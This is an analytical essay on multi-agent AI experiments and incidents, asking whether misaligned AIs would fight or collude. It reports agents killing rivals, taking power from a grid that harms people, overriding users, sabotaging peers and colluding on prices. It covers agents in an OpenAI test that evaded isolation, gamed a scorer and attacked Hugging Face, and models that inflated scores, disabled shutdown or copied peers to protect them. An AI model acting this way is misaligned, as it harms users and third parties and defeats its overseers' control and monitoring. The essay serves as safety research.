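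Some attackers were polite about it. One told its victim: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

These rates are uncertain. Every one is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials per condition. If so, a gap as large as GPT-4o's, from five attacks to one, would appear about 8% of the time even if the added sentence had no effect. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test. They did not repeat the two-agent test with more energy, so the evidence for an effect of scarcity comes from comparing quite different set-ups.

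The rules also gave an agent that cared only about surviving longer good reason to attack first. An agent that stayed still had about 20 steps to live, and killing its neighbour could roughly double that. The prompt mentioned no energy cost for attacking, so agreeing not to fight would have saved no energy, and an agent that waited risked being killed. It is more surprising that five of the eight models never attacked first.

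### Taking from humans

Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, DECIDE-SIM, includes humans as a third party. Four copies of the same model must survive for 13 turns, and each uses one unit of power per turn. They can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery or give power to each other. They can also tap a grid that yields 10 units. According to the prompt, the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and using it is forbidden and harms people.

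In the scarcest version, all four agents survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two versions, every agent starts with enough power to survive without taking any.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models in 570 runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Gemini 1.5 model almost never tapped the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it about 31 times per run when power was scarce and about 20 times even when it was most abundant. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 21 and 18. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the 11 models, but the choice of model had a larger effect.

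Qwen's agents took far more than they could use. Four agents need 52 units to last 13 turns, and 31 taps yield about 310 units. Bostrom's argument explains why an AI might keep a large reserve, but a reserve is no use to an agent whose only task ends on turn 13. The agents' behavior looks more like a habit of taking whatever is available than a plan.

The agents almost never shared power. Some models that did not tap the grid had survival rates below 50%, although dividing the battery equally would have saved everyone. The experiment's design may partly explain the lack of sharing, since an agent could give power to another only when both were at a discussion table together.

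In the runs that Mohammadi and Yavari describe in detail, the four agents emptied the battery within two turns and then all turned to the grid, taking power from people without having agreed to do so. Two misaligned AIs might likewise harm humans without forming a common front, if each takes whatever is easiest to get. But agents in DECIDE-SIM could not attack each other or steal each other's power, so the experiment cannot show whether they would rather take from humans than from other AIs.

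### Separate agents for separate users

All the language models in these two simulations are now old. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five much newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on tasks closer to real work. Several users shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either a single coordinator agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent. The separate agents could message each other in only some of the runs.

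In one of the four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In one scenario, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens and had 100 million. Paliskara and colleagues scored each group by the value of the jobs it finished, as a percentage of the best possible result:

| Who acted for the users | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
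|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could talk | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not talk | 7% | 2% |

Most of this loss came from idle agents and unfinished jobs rather than fighting. In the teams that could talk, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% with four users to 10% with sixteen. Teams also spent tokens on jobs they never finished. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. The problem had been that no one was setting priorities, not that the users had different goals.

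GPT and Qwen agents seized resources by killing or cutting back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such seizures usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without them, possibly because a seizure freed tokens for a more important job when nobody had agreed on priorities. A Claude model judged whether the other agents had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

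Letting agents message each other did not always improve results. In the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. They could read each other's notes on patients even without messaging, and Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without messages but only about 70% with them. In a task where assistants placed a group order or booking, at least one agent overrode another user's explicit request in 65% to 77% of runs. Many agents also committed the order before reading the message containing the request. Paliskara and colleagues partly fixed this by blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages.

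The coordinator resembles the joint successor that Dai proposed, since it pursues several parties' goals at once. The gap between 64% and 30% therefore gives a rough idea of what separate agents might gain by merging, but the coordinator had the further advantage of seeing every request from the start. The requests also left room for compromise, and no agent had its own stake in the outcome.

### When identical agents collide

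Two copies of one model may cooperate because each expects the other to think the same way, but thinking the same way is a disadvantage when they need to do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests across services. With five different models, groups left capacity unused even after they had seen a shared record of past successes.

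Giving the agents in a group different random numbers reduced the loss. With GPT-5.6-sol and a Gemini model, the experimenters used the same set of numbers and prompts in two conditions and changed only the grouping. Agents chose each service about equally often in both conditions, yet groups did markedly better when their members had different numbers. This improvement did not require the agents to become less selfish.

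Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. They all tried to get their own jobs through by repeating their requests, up to 30 times a second. This behavior did not require any agent to want the others to fail. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

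### Three agents and one codebase

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents did try to make each other fail. Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same program, but gave each copy a different programming language to use and did not mention the others. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out, shut down each other's processes and disguised their own work as a rival's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all the agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter some other way.

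The truces usually began when the agents realised that their rivals were following conflicting instructions rather than being hostile. In many of these runs, they apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly. This fits the argument that hidden information can cause a fight, though here the agents were mistaken about each other's motives rather than strength.

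More capable models were not simply more peaceful. Agents running Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. This is tolerable when the dispute is over test code, but two AIs fighting over a power station might not be able to undo the damage.

The final program could be in only one programming language, so the prize was indivisible in the sense Fearon and Powell discuss. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents found a solution similar to Powell's lottery. They held a tournament to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the codebase although nothing forced them to. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping".

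Anthropic set up this conflict deliberately by assigning incompatible tasks to agents that could lock each other out. The 98% therefore estimates how Mythos 5 ends such a dispute, not how often disputes arise. Anthropic says real deployments inspired the design, and it once observed a similar fight that broke out by accident. According to a passage from the Mythos 5 system card quoted on Hacker News, a technology forum, a fault sometimes started several agents working on mathematics problems in the same folder, with shared files and shared limits on their use of a service. Many killed the agents they shared with and tried to avoid being killed, for instance by using decoys.

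### Means to a goal, obedience or imitation

Agents can seek resources because resources help them achieve a goal, because the prompt steers them toward doing so, or because they are acting out a familiar human story. Each explanation leads to different expectations about misaligned AIs.

The agents in Gathering had no prompt and weren't trained on stories. They attacked because attacking got them more apples, as instrumental convergence predicts. But they learned this over millions of steps in one small world, which doesn't show that an AI would work it out in advance in a world it had never seen.

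Masumori and Ikegami favour imitation as the explanation for their results. They think human writing contains so much reasoning about survival that models absorb it as part of sensible behaviour. Another of their tests supports this. They told agents to collect treasure within 20 steps, but put a poison zone in the way and warned that any agent entering it would die soon. An agent that valued its life only as a means to the treasure should cross if it expected to get there alive, because it would have no use for its life afterwards. GPT-4o, the most frequent attacker in the two-agent test, complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. GPT-4o's reluctance looks more like human fear of death than instrumental reasoning, unless it expected the poison to kill it before it reached the treasure.

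The wording of a prompt can also greatly change behaviour. GPT-4o attacked less when the "game" sentence was added, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign that its aggression had been a genuine survival instinct. But the sentence may just as well have made the model play a different character. In DECIDE-SIM, Mohammadi and Yavari added messages telling agents that they felt guilty after tapping the grid. In the scarcest version, this cut Qwen's taps from about 31 per run to 7. Putting the same moral guidance in the prompt from the start cut them only to 21, partly because some agents planned to misbehave first and make up for it later.

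Anthropic's three-way dispute is the closest match to the argument from convergent goals. Nobody told the agents to sabotage anyone, but each had a task, found another agent in the way, and tried to remove it. However, each task came from a user, which seems typical of current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports occasional reckless or destructive acts in pursuit of users' goals, and few worrying acts that originated entirely with the model.

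An agent working for a user can stop and ask a person to decide when it finds that its instructions conflict with someone else's, but the paperclip AI has nobody to ask. If it conceded the codebase, it would also give up something it wants for its own sake. Frequent truces among today's agents are therefore weak evidence that misaligned AIs would make peace.

The attacks are also only weak evidence that misaligned AIs would fight. Many of these agents gained little by attacking or hoarding, and some wasted most of what they were competing for. An AI that was better at pursuing its own goal would be more likely to notice when a deal was worth more than a fight.

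Misaligned AIs may also lack stable goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* contrasts the classic worry, an AI that pursues the same misaligned goal in every context, with misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It describes the second kind as more dangerous when failures are correlated, as they may be among copies of one model. Most of the behaviour in these experiments depended on context, and a sentence about a game, a nearly empty battery or an unexplained rival was enough to change it. Bargaining theory is less useful for predicting such agents, because a deal that suits an agent in one situation may not suit it in the next.

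## Cases in which AI agents cooperated against people's intentions

The agents in Anthropic's three-way coding dispute sabotaged each other until they found a reason to stop. Other AI agents have cooperated from early on, against the interests of customers, developers or an outside company. Such cooperation is evidence for a common front only if the agents' own interests were opposed. Copies of one model that share a task are more like a single party than like rivals such as the paperclip AI and the diamond AI.

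### Rival sellers that keep prices high

Two firms that sell to the same customers are rivals, because a sale for one is often a lost sale for the other. If each firm sets the price that earns it the most given the other's price, prices settle at what we will call the competitive level. Both firms would earn more if both charged more, up to the price a monopolist would choose. This would come at their customers' expense, so the market is a small version of the contest between two AIs and humanity, with the firms as the AIs and the customers as humanity.

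Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in such a market for 300 rounds. Each agent set one firm's price, and after every round it saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation or reveal that the rival was an AI. The agents could not send each other messages.

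Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. With one version of the instructions, the firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. With another version, which stated that a lower price usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. These results came from GPT-4, now an old model, but a 2026 revision of the paper reports that they also hold for GPT-5.2 and for firms that use different kinds of agents.

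The agents tended to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. In the plans they wrote for themselves, nearly every mention of a price war was about avoiding one. To test whether this aim affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. But this aim can't be the whole explanation, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the plans mentioned price wars.

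Rivals can also divide a market instead of all charging more for the same product. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the market among themselves without being told to. This resembles two AIs splitting the power station's electricity and leaving people with less, although no agent in the study proposed terms to another.

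### When high prices last

Suppose the paperclip AI (A) and the diamond AI (B) both sell computing time to people. Each earns 50 per round if both charge a high price and 20 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 80 and the other earns 10. In a single round, A earns more by charging the low price, whatever B does.

Now suppose there is always another round, and B will charge the low price forever once A has cut. With a discount factor of γ, A compares:

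- **Keeping its price high:** 50/(1 − γ)
- **Cutting its price:** 80 + 20γ/(1 − γ)

Keeping the price high is better for A if its discount factor γ is above 0.5 and it expects B to notice a price cut. If B had only a 50% chance of noticing the cut in each round, γ would have to be above about 0.67.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a model of this kind to predict which differences between sellers would lower prices. They tested the predictions with agents built mainly on the language model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

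| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a simple trial-and-error learner | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
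| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The larger model set a high price first and the smaller one followed, so they cooperated despite their difference in ability. Cooperation failed between the language model and the trial-and-error learner, because the learner could not interpret the language model's prices as an invitation to keep prices high. This somewhat supports Goldstein's suggestion that building AIs with a variety of designs could make it harder for them to act together. But the learner was a very simple algorithm, and two advanced AIs with different designs would probably understand each other much better.

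Prices were higher with three sellers than with two, but adding more sellers eventually lowered them. This is evidence against assuming that a larger group of AIs would be more united, as in the four-party coalition example, where three AIs could expel humans together. However, each seller could win customers by undercutting the others, while the AIs in that example gained nothing by cheating their partners.

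How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market, in which the products were identical and the cheapest seller got every customer. Most standard pricing algorithms charge little more than their costs there. Language models that were given a full record of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. When the models were given only summaries of their own profits and updated a range of possible prices every 25 rounds, competition between them drove prices down towards cost.

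Bichler and colleagues also paired agents that were set up differently. In some of these markets, one agent set a high price and the other learned to undercut it slightly. The first sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. Both prices could stay well above cost, even though the agents repeatedly took sales from each other. Rivals can therefore leave a third party worse off without a stable truce.

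Reading agents' reasoning is not a reliable way to detect collusion, because an honest account of how an agent chose its price may not contain anything that looks like a plot. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The model that colluded most was open about its intention to cooperate, but the structure of its stated reasoning did not match its behavior. The model whose reasoning best matched its behavior also kept prices above the competitive level.

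### How far the sellers resemble misaligned AIs

These experiments are the best evidence so far that AI rivals can settle into an arrangement at a third party's expense, because each seller could have gained by taking the other's customers. Many of the pairs were copies of one model, so reasoning alike may have helped them. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because prices also stayed high when the sellers were models of different sizes or agents with different set-ups.

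The agents may have been imitating people, since language models learn from text that includes business advice and economics textbooks. Fish and colleagues could not determine what in GPT-4's training led it to avoid price wars. An AI that keeps prices high because managers usually do might behave quite differently in a contest that no manager has faced.

Patience helped the sellers keep prices high because none could put its rival out of business, so there was always another round in which to punish a price cut. When power is shifting, patience instead gives a declining AI more reason to attack. If one AI could destroy another's data centres in one blow, the victim could not retaliate later, so the threat of retaliation that keeps sellers' prices high would not deter the attack.

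The customers were also much weaker than humanity would be. They followed a formula that made them buy less when prices rose. They had no regulator, and they could not offer one seller a long contract to undercut the other, as humans might offer one AI half of all resources to abandon the other. Keeping prices high carried little risk for the sellers, while AIs that tried to take power from humans could both be shut down.

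### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Cooperation among AI agents went much further in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of them. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but many found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

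The trouble began when agents were given tasks that were impossible by mistake. They soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face held information about how it worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

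Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and concluded that the main motive was to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. Understanding the scorer was the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records of other agents' work was the primary motive for about 30%. The classification identified helping other agents or the group as a motive for only 21, but many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

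Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One hesitated to end its run and waste its very large remaining budget, but other agents urged it to. It eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like many of the volunteers, it believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing by seeing a forbidden answer.

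Most of these agents were not rivals, because one agent's success did not lower another's score. A method for fooling the scorer was as easy to share as the paperclip AI's turbine design. Most of the agents were also copies of one model. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to a single internal OpenAI model.

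The agents in Anthropic's coding dispute were also copies of one model, so being copies does not by itself explain the cooperation. The OpenAI agents, however, had much the same problem to solve, and they clashed mainly when they interfered with each other's work. One complained that somebody "reckless or malign" had overwritten shared work after it had asked them to wait. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

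The agents were not trying to take power from humans, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But they often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found no attempt to alert a human. Some agents objected, but their objections rarely changed what the group did. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

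This is weak evidence about whether A and B would ally, but it is relevant to how strong each might be. If the paperclip AI runs as hundreds of copies with the same goal, those copies might organise themselves within hours. Humans would then face one large group, even if it never reached an agreement with the diamond AI.

OpenAI restricted the investigation to a short period and a set list of questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that much of the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. In one case, an AI analyst failed to spell out that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive, though Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate. The figures on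 motives are only rough estimates.

The cooperation may also have been less spontaneous than it looked. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If cheating together earned them higher scores, training could have taught them to look for partners.

### Protecting other models from shutdown

In a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues, a model had to evaluate another AI agent or manage the files that contained it. An honest evaluation or an ordinary clean-up would get the other agent shut down or deleted. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), models sometimes inflated the other agent's scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the agent to another server. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune that the prompt had not mentioned protecting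 other agents.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Models favoured the other agent even when records described it as uncooperative, and usually protected it more when the two had worked well together. The direction of this effect was fairly consistent, but its size varied. For Gemini 3 Flash, some rates differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points.

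The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI. This is evidence against the idea that the models were loyal to other AIs. They may instead have learned a general reluctance to harm a colleague, which would be just as likely to make an AI protect people from another AI.

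Still, this reluctance could undermine plans to have AIs supervise each other. When the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 protected the other agent, its reasoning almost always acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. Some Claude models openly refused to help shut the other agent down, so their supervisors at least knew of the refusal.

The tests did not give the models opposed interests. Even when the other agent was uncooperative, the evaluator had nothing to gain from its removal. A closer test of A and B would be to promise the evaluator the other agent's computing power if that agent is shut down. Inflating the other agent's score would then mean giving up something the evaluator could use.
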